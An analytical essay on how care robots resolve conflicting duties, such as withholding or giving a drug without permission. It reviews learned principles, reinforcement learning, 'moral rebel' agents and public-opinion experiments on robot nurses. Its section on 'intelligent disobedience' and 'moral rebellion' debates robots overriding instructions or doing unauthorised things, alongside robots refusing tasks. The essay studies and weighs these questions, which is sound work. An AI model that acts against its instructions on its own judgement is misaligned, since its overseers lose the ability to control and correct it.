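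### Learning a principle from cases

The Andersons' elder-care robot weighs duties such as respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, following the doctor's instructions and keeping the battery charged. Applied ethicists supply cases in which they agree on the right action, and a learning program derives a general principle from those cases. The program scores how far an action satisfies or violates each duty. The principle specifies how large an advantage on one duty justifies a given loss on another.

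In the standard example, a robot reminds a resident to take medicine, and the resident does not take it. The robot can report this to a care worker, which protects the resident's health, or only record it, which respects the resident's choice. The scores below are made up to show how the method works. They run from −2, a serious violation of a duty, to 2.

| Missed medicine | Avoiding harm (report / record) | Autonomy (report / record) | Reporting compared with recording |
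|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 2 / −2 | −1 / 1 | 4 better on harm, 2 worse on autonomy |
| Blood pressure tablet | 2 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 3 better on harm, 2 worse on autonomy |
| Mild painkiller | 1 / 0 | −1 / 1 | 1 better on harm, 2 worse on autonomy |

Suppose the ethicists agree that the robot should report the missed insulin but only record the missed painkiller. The program could then learn to report a missed dose whenever reporting is at least k points better on harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. A k of 2, 3 or 4 fits both judgments. The robot would report the missed blood pressure tablet if k is 2 or 3, but not if it is 4, so the ethicists have to judge that case too. If they cannot agree, the Andersons would not let a machine act alone in that area.

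With this method, a robot can distinguish agony from a headache. In Rob's original case, giving the drug might score four points higher than waiting for relief of pain and two points lower for following instructions, much like reporting the missed insulin. For a headache, the advantage in relief might be only one point, and Rob would wait. People can also inspect the cases behind each clause of the principle, so Rob could tell the supervisor which earlier judgements it had relied on.

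The robot's decision, however, depends heavily on the scores. Someone has to decide that a night of agony counts as −2, and Rob has to recognise such a night when it occurs. The Andersons say that in their projects the learned principle has produced ethical behaviour even in situations they did not anticipate. That is plausible when a new situation combines familiar duties in a new way, but a principle learned from cases with one patient doesn't cover fairness between two. The Andersons also require the learning process to resolve every contradiction. Neely, their co-author, doubts that this is always possible, since every ethical theory has its limits.

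### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask whether a care robot should bring a patient a fourth glass of wine, and their critics in Poulsen and colleagues' paper give different answers. Poulsen applies his fixed order, in which wellbeing always comes before pleasure. The Andersons see a conflict between autonomy and the duty to prevent harm, which the doctor's advice can help settle. The doctor may have asked the robot to contact her if the patient drinks more than a certain amount, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or interact with the patient's medicines. In that case, they say, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.

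The Andersons' reason does not fully support their conclusion. A request to be told about heavy drinking does not authorise the robot to withhold wine from a competent adult, who is entitled to ignore the doctor's advice. The robot could bring the wine and also inform the doctor, if the patient has agreed to that arrangement.

Neely thinks that what the robot should do depends mainly on what it is for. If it is a second pair of hands, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its user wants, whether a sock or a syringe of heroin. If its task is to look after the patient's health, it should probably refuse, because a patient who agrees to have such a robot accepts some paternalism. But she adds that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that in palliative care the comfort of a drink may matter more than its effect on their health.

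Her account explains why a robot should respond differently to the same request in different homes. But a patient who agrees to have a care robot has not necessarily agreed to each of its refusals, especially if they needed a robot and were offered only one kind. Patients would have more control if they could decide beforehand, as Emma could while sober, which requests the robot should question.

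### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated the medication dilemma with a robot whose operators can adjust its priorities. The resident keeps postponing the reminder, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can report this, record it or remind the resident again.

The robot's rules are to obey the resident and to report anyone who acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It may break a rule only if the most similar cases in its memory support the exception and the exception also fits the robot's "character". A care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged these cases. The character is a group of settings for how much weight the robot gives to autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it will accept.

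Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters on six cases, which combined three medicines (a painkiller, a blood pressure drug and insulin) with either no or two previously missed doses. In both insulin cases, and with the blood pressure drug after two missed doses, all four robots alerted the care worker at the same point, because the practitioner's judgements supported the rule. They differed most over the painkiller. When the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot that valued autonomy and accepted risk reminded the resident again and eventually just recorded the missed dose. One that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker, and a third that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding the resident indefinitely.

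Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this last behaviour is not ideal but call it predictable. It is also hard to reconcile with the robot's own measure of autonomy, which scores reporting at −0.7 and the f-th follow-up at −0.1f. An eighth follow-up would score −0.8, so reminding the resident again would violate their autonomy more than reporting would.

Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 to 5. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, and it went to a robot of moderate character that repeatedly asked a resident to take a painkiller. The ethicists had to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account, so the ratings partly measure whether the robots behaved in line with their settings. One ethicist thought the two robots that gave the most weight to autonomy should have overridden the practitioner about the blood pressure drug after two missed doses.

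This robot would handle Rob's patient badly without some changes. It ranks medicines by the danger of missing a dose, which puts painkillers at the bottom. It has no separate measure of pain, so it would give a patient in agony the same weight as one with a dull ache. The omission is understandable, since Ramanayake and Nallur describe their simulation as simplified and not ready for real use, but it shows how much a weighing method depends on what its designers chose to measure.

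### Learning priorities from corrections

A robot can also start without any priorities and learn them when people correct it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, combined Horty's default rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Her simulated robot delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge. It may collide with people on the bridge and push them into the river, and other people may fall in by themselves. It can learn two rules:

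- If somebody is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If somebody is drowning, rescue them.

Dargasz defines a conflict by what the robot can do next. Let T(φ, s) be the set of actions that comply with obligation φ in situation s. Two obligations φ and φ′ conflict if no action complies with both:

T(φ, s) ∩ T(φ′, s) = ∅

The ban on pushing usually allows the robot several actions, but the duty to rescue allows only the move that its rescue training selects. The two obligations conflict when that move would make the robot collide with somebody on the bridge. Rob's obligations also conflict if only the drug would relieve the pain, because the duty to relieve pain then requires Rob to give the drug and the ban on giving the drug forbids it.

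The test can indicate a conflict where a person would see none. Suppose the robot could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. Waiting does not count as complying with the duty to rescue, because it is not the move the robot's rescue training has taught it to make. If rescue has priority, the robot will push its way across.

When obligations conflict, the robot follows the rule with the higher priority. If it has not learned a priority, it chooses at random. Dargasz explains the random choice with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally tempting piles of hay. A "moral judge", either a person or a group, can then correct the robot by naming the obligation it should have followed and the reason for it. If that rule is new, the robot adds it. In either case, it ranks the rule above the ones it acted on.

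In the experiments, the judge was a program that ranked rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge. Dargasz then tested the robot in 1,000 episodes. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 of them, and the robot rescued everyone each time. It faced a conflict in 44 episodes and pushed somebody off the bridge in all of those and no others, so it had learned the priority perfectly. It is harder to say whether the priority is right. Dargasz defends it on the assumption that the judge has no information about how long a person in the water will last or how likely a collision is to push anyone in. Pushing someone who can be rescued is also much less serious than pushing someone who will drown, but the robot's rules treat the two the same.

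On the first morning, Rob would in effect choose at random. If it gives the drug and the supervisor objects that it had no permission, Rob will rank the ban above pain relief. It will then withhold the drug on every later morning when it cannot get permission, however bad the pain, because its rule mentions only "pain". The supervisor may have meant something narrower, perhaps that Rob should have waited another ten minutes. To learn that, Rob would need separate facts about severity and waiting time, and corrections for each. If two supervisors gave opposite corrections, each rule would be ranked above the other, because the procedure only adds rankings and never removes them.

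Still, the method makes good use of feedback that people can easily give. A supervisor may be unable to assign a number to agony but can tell Rob, "you should have waited, because you had no permission", and later check how Rob interpreted the remark.

### An assigned task against other duties

Robots usually have a job to finish when another duty arises. *Moral Rebel Agents*, by Héctor Muñoz-Avila, David Aha and Paola Rizzo, compares five simulated agents in this position. A user tells a rescue vehicle to save a particular victim, and it may come across others on the way. The vehicle moves on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. It can carry two people and has 45 units of time to reach each victim. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm.

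Some of the agents judge whether to make a detour by the utility of the resulting situation:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps, once with hazards that slowed the vehicle and once with hazards that did not. The table shows the results for the hazards that did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | What it does | Assigned victims rescued |
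|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Goes straight to the assigned victim | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up others nearby if this raises U | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Goes to the assigned victim but avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks up others nearby but avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people per run, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither entered a hazard zone. When each hazard cell added five units of time, the amoral agent saved only 72.6 per cent of its assigned victims because its direct route had become slower. The deontic and dutiful agents still saved about 81 per cent of theirs, and the dutiful agent rescued the most people of the five agents.

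*Moral Rebel Agents* presents these results as evidence that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. The formula suggests another explanation. Suppose a second victim is four cells away and the route is clear. Picking this person up adds 50 points and subtracts 4 for the time taken, a net gain of 46. If the detour means that the assigned victim dies ten steps later, the agent does not count the loss of 100 points, because its calculation stops at the pick-up. The utilitarian agent therefore abandons people partly because it does not look far enough ahead. The dutiful agent has some of this foresight because it checks whether it can still reach the assigned victim. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead might do as well without valuing the commitment for its own sake.

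When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, while the deontic agent lost nearly one in five because it obeyed the norm. A norm against driving through fire normally protects the vehicle and its passengers, but these simulated hazards harmed nobody, so the rule served no purpose. Rob would similarly be following a rule that served no purpose if it withheld a harmless drug.

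If we treat the permission rule as a norm of this kind, the dutiful agent would never give Rob's patient the drug, because no amount of utility outweighs a norm. It would only change the patient's position or play some music between its tasks. The design resolves conflicts between a job and a good deed, but in Rob's case the good deed, giving the drug, itself breaks the norm.

### Whether robots should depart from their instructions

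Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo call a justified departure from an assigned task "moral rebellion". They draw on earlier work on "intelligent disobedience", the idea that a machine should refuse or modify a harmful instruction while still trying to achieve what the user wanted. Under Microsoft's stricter draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, a model should fail a task rather than work around a rule. If Rob followed this code, it would leave the drug in the cupboard and report that the patient is still in pain.

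The two positions are compatible in many cases. A robot that refuses to drive through a hazard does less than its user asked, which is what it should do under the strict view. The positions differ on whether a robot may do something nobody has authorised, as Rob would if it gave the drug.

Strict rules have practical advantages. If a robot may set a rule aside when the need is great enough, people can exaggerate the need. A patient who wanted more of a drug, for example, would soon learn to overstate their pain. A flaw in the robot's judgement would also recur in every home that used the same software. Winfield adds that robots with ethical rules are unusually vulnerable to tampering. He and a colleague made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than a line of its code. But tampering can also remove a strict rule, so this vulnerability counts against relying on any rule inside the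 robot, strict or flexible.

Failing a task can also make things worse. An office program that stops halfway leaves an unfinished document, but Rob's patient is largely immobile and may have no other help. The Andersons insist that ethics requires the best available action, even if it sometimes causes harm. For example, a robot looking after a small child might have to push the child over to prevent them from running in front of a car, which a rule against pushing people would forbid.

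The provider can avoid much of this dispute by writing exceptions in advance. A robot that gives one dose under an "unless" clause is following its rule, and the people who wrote the clause are responsible for it. In emergencies nobody foresaw, the strict view seems right as long as robots are poor judges of the facts. Disobedience is attractive in Rob's story because we are told that Rob knows the drug is harmless and reads the patient's pain correctly, but few real robots could be so sure of either.

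### Looking for a third option or asking a person

Before choosing between two bad options, a robot can look for a third. Rob does this when it offers to change the patient's position, and it could also try to reach a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor authorized to approve the drug.

Language models may be useful because they can propose options that a robot's designers did not list. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues assembled 307 moral conflicts, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. Each conflict began with two options. The researchers added a compromise, which keeps something important from each side, and a "reframed" option, which changes the problem, for instance by bringing in a person the original options ignored. Five people and 15 language models chose among the four options.

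People wrote the added options for 164 of the conflicts, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote them for the rest. The human participants chose an added option 60.4 per cent of the time when people had written it and 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. The language models chose one 41 per cent of the time when people had written it and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. People and GPT-5 wrote options for different conflicts, so this does not prove that the models prefer machine-written options. But it is a reason not to let a language model be the only judge of options that a language model has proposed.

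Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives written by people with those from three models. Evaluators generally preferred the models' alternatives, which met the structural and ethical criteria better, but there was a trade-off between an option's structure and its practicality. Rob needs practicality most. Asking the night nurse to approve the dose would work well in a hospital, but not in a house where the line is dead. A half dose would be a poor compromise because it still breaks the permission rule and may leave the patient in pain. In the film-based conflicts about safety and security, few people chose the added options, perhaps because people want a decisive answer when someone is in danger.

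A robot can also pass the decision to a person. De Sanctis and colleagues' robot does this when a patient who values privacy wants the door closed during exercise but the room is at 26 degrees or more. It asks the patient whether it may leave the door open. If the patient agrees, the session begins. If not, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not start. Asking is appropriate here because the patient is present, can answer at once, and has the right to decide about their own privacy.

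The Andersons would keep people involved wherever ethicists disagree about the right action. Ben Byford, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, objects that people are often too slow, for example when a driverless car is about to crash. Home care usually leaves more time. Rob's patient could probably wait ten minutes while Rob tried three phone numbers. The designers still have to decide what Rob does if nobody answers.

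### Two people with equal claims

None of these methods can decide which spouse gets the last dose when the married couple are in equal pain, unless the robot finds some difference between the two. A learned principle would give the spouses equal scores, so it helps no more than a ranking of duties.

A robot that always recalculates the best action can fail to meet either of two conflicting obligations. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu described a small robot that predicted the consequences of its possible moves and tried to stop other robots, standing in for people, from reaching a danger zone. It could protect one of them by getting in the way. When two headed for danger at the same time, it sometimes turned from one to the other until it was too late to save either. The robot had no rule for keeping to its earlier choice, so a small change in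 the others' positions could make it switch.

Random choice avoids this only if the robot draws once and keeps to the result. Dargasz's procedure chooses again at every step for as long as two unranked rules conflict. Suppose a robot is standing between two people, each ten steps away in opposite directions, and tosses a fair coin before every step. The probability that it walks straight to one of them is

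2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512.

Most of the time it would wander back and forth, much as Winfield's robot did.

Many cases that look symmetrical contain a difference that matters. When several people are in the water, Dargasz's robot goes to the nearest first, because its training rewards it for getting everybody out quickly. Under the rules of the program that acts as its moral judge, it should start with whoever fell in first. Either policy is easier to defend than a coin toss, since one saves time and the other helps the person who has been in danger longest. A robot should look for differences like these before it draws lots, but it should ignore irrelevant ones. Giving the dose to the husband because his name comes first in the database would be as arbitrary as a coin toss and less fair, because he would win every time.

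If no relevant difference remains, a lottery is defensible because it gives each spouse the same chance. Rob should tell them both how it decided. That reason for a lottery does not apply to Rob's original case, which involves only one patient. If giving and withholding the drug were equally justified, a coin toss would not be wrong, but a fixed policy would be better because the patient and the supervisor would know what to expect. Dargasz's robot also chooses at random when nobody has yet taught it which obligation takes priority, but the lack of a taught priority is not evidence that the obligations are equally weighty. An untrained Rob would leave about half of such patients in agony until someone corrected it.

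## How people judge a robot that must choose

Patients, relatives and staff will judge a care robot's decisions, whatever method it uses to make them. Psychologists usually study such judgements with vignettes, short stories that differ only in a few details, such as whether the nurse is a person or a robot. Each participant typically reads one version and rates what the nurse did, and the researchers compare the average ratings for each version.

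### A nurse who is told to use force

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, use a story set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it, but the nurse knows, from experience or from a medical database, that it is not absolutely necessary. The nurse is either a woman called Lena or a robot with a similar name. The story ends with the nurse either medicating the patient by force or defying the physician and respecting the refusal. The physician's order creates a role-based obligation, while the patient's claim not to be forced applies to everyone, though compulsory treatment may weaken that claim.

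An anthropologist first read the version with a forceful robot to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. They mostly reacted with aversion and fear, and many thought so much about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some found a human more unnerving, because she would know what she was doing to the patient. Others said they could at least ask her for her reasons, and a 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could check with the doctor what the order meant. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

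Laakasuo and colleagues then recruited 2,103 people for four experiments (2,150 according to their abstract) and analysed the answers of about 1,880. Participants rated the nurse from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as that the nurse's actions were "morally right" or "inhumane". The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, leaving out the variation explained by the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

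| What else the story varied | People analysed | Human or robot nurse | Force or respect | Extra effect of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The nurse's competence | 981 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Whether the patient died | 267 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Human or AI physician | 500 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

On average, participants preferred the nurse who respected the refusal. They rated forced medication lower when a robot carried it out than when a human did, by 0.97 points in the first experiment, but rated robot and human nurses about equally for respecting the refusal. The combination in the last column measures this robot penalty, which appeared in all four experiments.

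The penalty does not seem to come from doubts about the robot's ability. It was 0.58 points when the story described both nurses as competent and 0.68 when it described them as making constant mistakes. Competence affected ratings more than anything else in that experiment. The published effect size is 0.20, but its test statistic implies about 0.08. Participants also rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying the physician than for defying the order, which makes sense because someone who keeps making mistakes has less reason to trust their own judgement over a doctor's. The same should be true of an incompetent robot, yet participants still preferred that robot to disobey.

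In the experiment on outcomes, the patient either stayed the same or died the next day of a sudden illness. The death lowered ratings of every decision (an effect of 0.07), and the robot penalty for using force was 0.56 points if the patient lived and 0.70 if the patient died. In the last experiment, an AI physician sometimes gave the order, which made no significant difference overall. People approved slightly more of disobeying an AI than a human (0.01), and most of all when the disobedient nurse was a robot. Laakasuo and colleagues report a robot penalty of 1.44 points for this experiment, but judging by the spread of the ratings, this figure seems to be the sum of the penalties under the two physicians, which would make each about 0.7.

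Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of a moral principle. But in every version of the story, the nurse disobeys the physician by respecting the patient's refusal, so people may simply prefer humane treatment, as the researchers acknowledge. A story in which the physician tells the nurse to accept the refusal, and the nurse uses force anyway, would help separate the two explanations. People also don't always prefer that the nurse respect a refusal. In a further experiment with 403 people, which varied how well colleagues liked the nurse, the nurse's decision had no significant overall effect, and participants wanted an unpopular human nurse to follow orders.

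### A refusal without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story for 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, provides home care to a woman with a physical illness but no cognitive impairment. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, and then either respects the decision or tells her, without using force, that she will have to take the medicine.

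| Average rating of Lena (1 to 7) | Respects the refusal | Does not accept it | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Respecting the refusal made Lena seem much warmer but slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trust appeared only when she had argued for the medicine by citing its benefits. In that case, participants rated her trustworthiness 5.54 when she insisted and 5.01 when she accepted the refusal.

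Participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30, an effect of 0.116) and found her a little warmer. But they rated the robot's conduct just as acceptable as hers, even when it did not accept a patient's refusal, so the robot penalty disappeared. This is most likely because no force was used, and a patient who is told she will have to take a pill can still keep her mouth shut. That explanation is not certain, because Soares and colleagues also used a different scale and sampled different countries.

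*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. People approved less of an AI doctor than of a human one for withdrawing life support from a comatose patient. They approved of the two about equally when the doctor kept the life support on, or when a conscious patient asked to die and the doctor complied.

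These results suggest that people object to a robot in particular when it does something drastic to a patient who has not agreed to it. Rob's patient asks for the drug, so people might not have this objection if Rob gives it. But none of these experiments includes a patient who wants a medicine that a rule forbids, and people may judge a robot that acts without permission more harshly than one that holds back.

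### Robots and the runaway train

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported what they call the first comparison of people's moral judgements about humans and robots. They ran two experiments with 316 people, using dilemmas in which an agent can save several people by letting one die. Participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to make this sacrifice, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not making it.

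Malle and Scheutz's follow-up with Jodi Forlizzi and John Voiklis, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), added drawings to the story. A train with no brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a robot or a stationary AI can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the first experiment, participants gave the human far more blame for switching the train (47.9 points) than for leaving it alone (27.8). They gave a mechanical-looking robot slightly less blame for switching it (24.0) than for leaving it alone (31.4). Like the human, a humanoid robot with the same description received more blame for switching the train than for leaving it alone, although the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant.

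The effect is fragile. It vanished when the story described the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner", and it did not appear in a second experiment with 941 people. A third experiment, with 423 people, again found the reversed pattern only for the mechanical robot, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In each experiment, between 23 and 36 per cent of participants said that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame. Many of them gave the robot zero blame, which lowered the robots' average blame ratings.

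Later findings are mixed too. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, report that subsequent studies, including one in Japan, consistently found that people blame a robot more than a human for standing by. However, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the Japanese participants did not judge either agent more morally wrong than the other. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people blamed an AI more than a human for acting in the train case.

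In an experiment by Starr and colleagues, a repairman asks a human or robot assistant whether to switch the train. Participants rated the assistant's blame from 0 to 10. When the advice was not to switch, the robot averaged 5.3 and the human 3.4. When the advice was to switch, the robot averaged 4.2 and the human 3.3. These averages exclude the 39 per cent of participants in the robot condition who refused to blame a robot. If the pattern holds in care, people might still blame a robot for bad advice even when it leaves the decision to a nurse.

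### Why the results point different ways

People tend to blame a robot for holding back in the train story, but they disapprove of it for going ahead in the hospital story. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found a general dislike of such machines in medicine, law, driving and the military. That dislike cannot explain both reactions, because it should lower ratings of a robot whatever it decides, and people rated the robot nurse about as highly as the human one when it respected the refusal.

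Another explanation is that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) attributes this conclusion to more than 80 randomized experiments. The explanation fits the train story, where switching results in three fewer deaths. It also partly fits the hospital story, because forcing an inessential medicine on someone achieves little. But the patient's death lowered the robot nurse's and the human nurse's ratings about equally, and it should have lowered the robot's more if people judged robots more by outcomes. This is an imperfect test because the death was unrelated to the medicine.

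The studies also measured different things. Malle and Scheutz asked how much blame an agent deserved, whereas Laakasuo and colleagues averaged ratings of how respectful, insensitive or considerate the nurse was. A person who thinks a robot cannot deserve blame may still call what it did inhumane.

The most plausible explanation, though, is that participants judge each choice by its effect on the people involved. In the train story, four people die if the robot does nothing, and nobody has refused anything. In the hospital story, doing nothing causes little harm, and the patient has refused. Participants may expect a robot both to prevent serious harm and to leave people alone when they refuse. These expectations don't strongly conflict in either story, as they would if a patient refused a life-saving medicine.

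Evidence from rescue dilemmas suggests that people do not simply want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim of an accident than for saving the two people who had caused it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* adds that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Laakasuo and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that no existing theory predicts where people will judge robots and humans differently.

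In Rob's case, both lines of research suggest that many people would favour giving the drug, because withholding it leaves a person in agony who has asked for relief. But Bigman and Gray's results suggest caution, since people who dislike machines making medical decisions may want a robot that waits for a human.

### Explanations after the choice

Scheutz and Malle want Rob to justify its decision to the supervisor afterwards. Evidence that this would reduce blame is encouraging but limited. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips as evidence that explanations can reduce the blame an artificial agent receives after a moral violation. In their own experiments on life support, people judged AI doctors less favourably than human doctors, partly because they thought an AI was less able to explain itself. They also cite interviews with 30 physicians who were unwilling to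 accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons. The care home residents also feared a robot they could not question.

It is less clear what a good justification would contain. Malle and Scheutz found that people who accepted robots as moral agents mostly judged them on the same grounds as humans, such as how many lives were at stake, what was permissible and whether the agent had a choice. On that evidence, Rob would do better to mention the severe pain, the safe drug and the unanswered calls than to quote a utility score. Soares and colleagues varied the reason Lena gave and found no effect on how acceptable or responsible people thought she was. But Lena gave a reason in every version, always before deciding, so the experiment does not show whether giving a reason is better than giving none.

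An explanation can also reduce blame when it should not, because a patient may find a language model's made-up justification as convincing as an accurate one. To find out whether the robot acted well, a provider therefore has to compare the explanation with the robot's records, even if complaints have stopped.

### Language models that choose whom to help first

What people consider acceptable may vary between countries, and a language model that controls a robot could impose one set of priorities everywhere. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested this with nine imagined choices about whom a robot should help first. Three involved care:

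- three residents or one in dementia therapy, where those left out risk severe distress
- a child or a grandparent who needs a companion overnight
- a chief executive or a homeless patient who needs a rehabilitation session

The other six were set in education and public services. Ng and Kasneci put each choice to four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), all older systems by the time the paper appeared. They used English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They also tested four kinds of prompt. The first gave only the situation, the second added the country, the third also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth also included examples of local preferences. With 100 runs of each combination, the models made 57,600 decisions.

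The Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, provides a comparison. People in all four countries leaned towards sparing the larger group, the young and people of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale where the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1, the United States scored 0.68 for sparing more people and Japan scored 0.

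Ng and Kasneci then asked whether the models ranked the countries in the same order. For each pair of countries, a model agrees with the benchmark if it favours the larger group more often where the human preference is stronger. If C pairs agree, D disagree and T are tied, the score is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D + T).

Four countries make six pairs, so a model with four agreements, one disagreement and one tie would score (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. A perfect match scores 1, and a score near 0 means the model's ranking is unrelated to the human one.

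Overall the models scored 0.086. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315. Ng and Kasneci classed about 31 per cent of the English and Spanish results as well calibrated, but only about 18 per cent of the Chinese and Japanese ones. Naming the country in the prompt did not help, and adding a request for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to −0.079. Including examples of local preferences raised it to 0.319, but the examples described the preferences in the benchmark, so the gain is less impressive than it looks.

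In care, 36.5 per cent of results followed the human ranking of countries. Another 26.6 per cent favoured the expected group but reversed the ranking of countries, a higher share than in education or services. In the dementia scenario, 23 per cent of results did not distinguish between countries, compared with 69 per cent when the robot had to evacuate a hotel. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, but they mostly favoured the older person in a public-service scenario. GPT-4o often chose the homeless patient over the chief executive in every run, but usually put a celebrity before an ordinary traveller when rebooking tickets.

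These inconsistencies are more worrying than the low scores. In the status dilemmas posed in English, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini about 90 per cent. A patient's place in the queue could therefore depend on which model the care home bought, and that is hard to defend under any view of justice.

Agreement with the benchmark is a doubtful goal. A robot that matched national preferences about status more closely could be readier to treat the executive first, although social status gives nobody a stronger claim to rehabilitation. Ng and Kasneci say they are describing preferences, not recommending them. They also acknowledge that preferences about fatal car crashes may not carry over to therapy sessions, and that they used only one scenario per setting for each type of choice. Their forced choice left out the options a care worker would try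 first, such as shortening both sessions or drawing lots.

### What opinion evidence can show

Vignettes measure what people expect of an imagined robot, and small changes in wording can alter their answers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that, in one case, the pattern of responsibility ratings reversed after the researchers removed references to mental states from the stories and clarified the question. Most participants in Soares and colleagues' experiment found the story realistic, but reading about a nurse who insists is very different from depending on one every day.

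Researchers recruited mostly lay people, in libraries, through online survey sites or among acquaintances. In Soares and colleagues' sample, 19 per cent worked in health care and 11.5 per cent had ever needed care at home. The 30 Finnish residents are more like the people who would live with such robots, but they heard only the version in which the robot used force. Like the polls about who owns a care robot, these experiments are more useful for learning what troubles people than for estimating how many patients would object.

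Average ratings also obscure how much people accept. Participants in Soares and colleagues' study preferred Lena to respect the refusal, but they still rated the insistent Lena 4.54 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. Designers could reasonably conclude that insisting will make a robot seem colder, but not that most people think it is wrong.

Such findings matter to care providers because patients who fear a robot may avoid asking it for help. If residents want someone they can question, the provider can have a nurse available to explain what the robot did. But even a large majority opinion would not establish which of two obligations overrides the other. People rated the nurse's decision lower when the patient died of a sudden illness the next day. The story did not link the death to the decision, and the nurse could not have foreseen it, so the death gave the nurse no reason to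 have decided differently.
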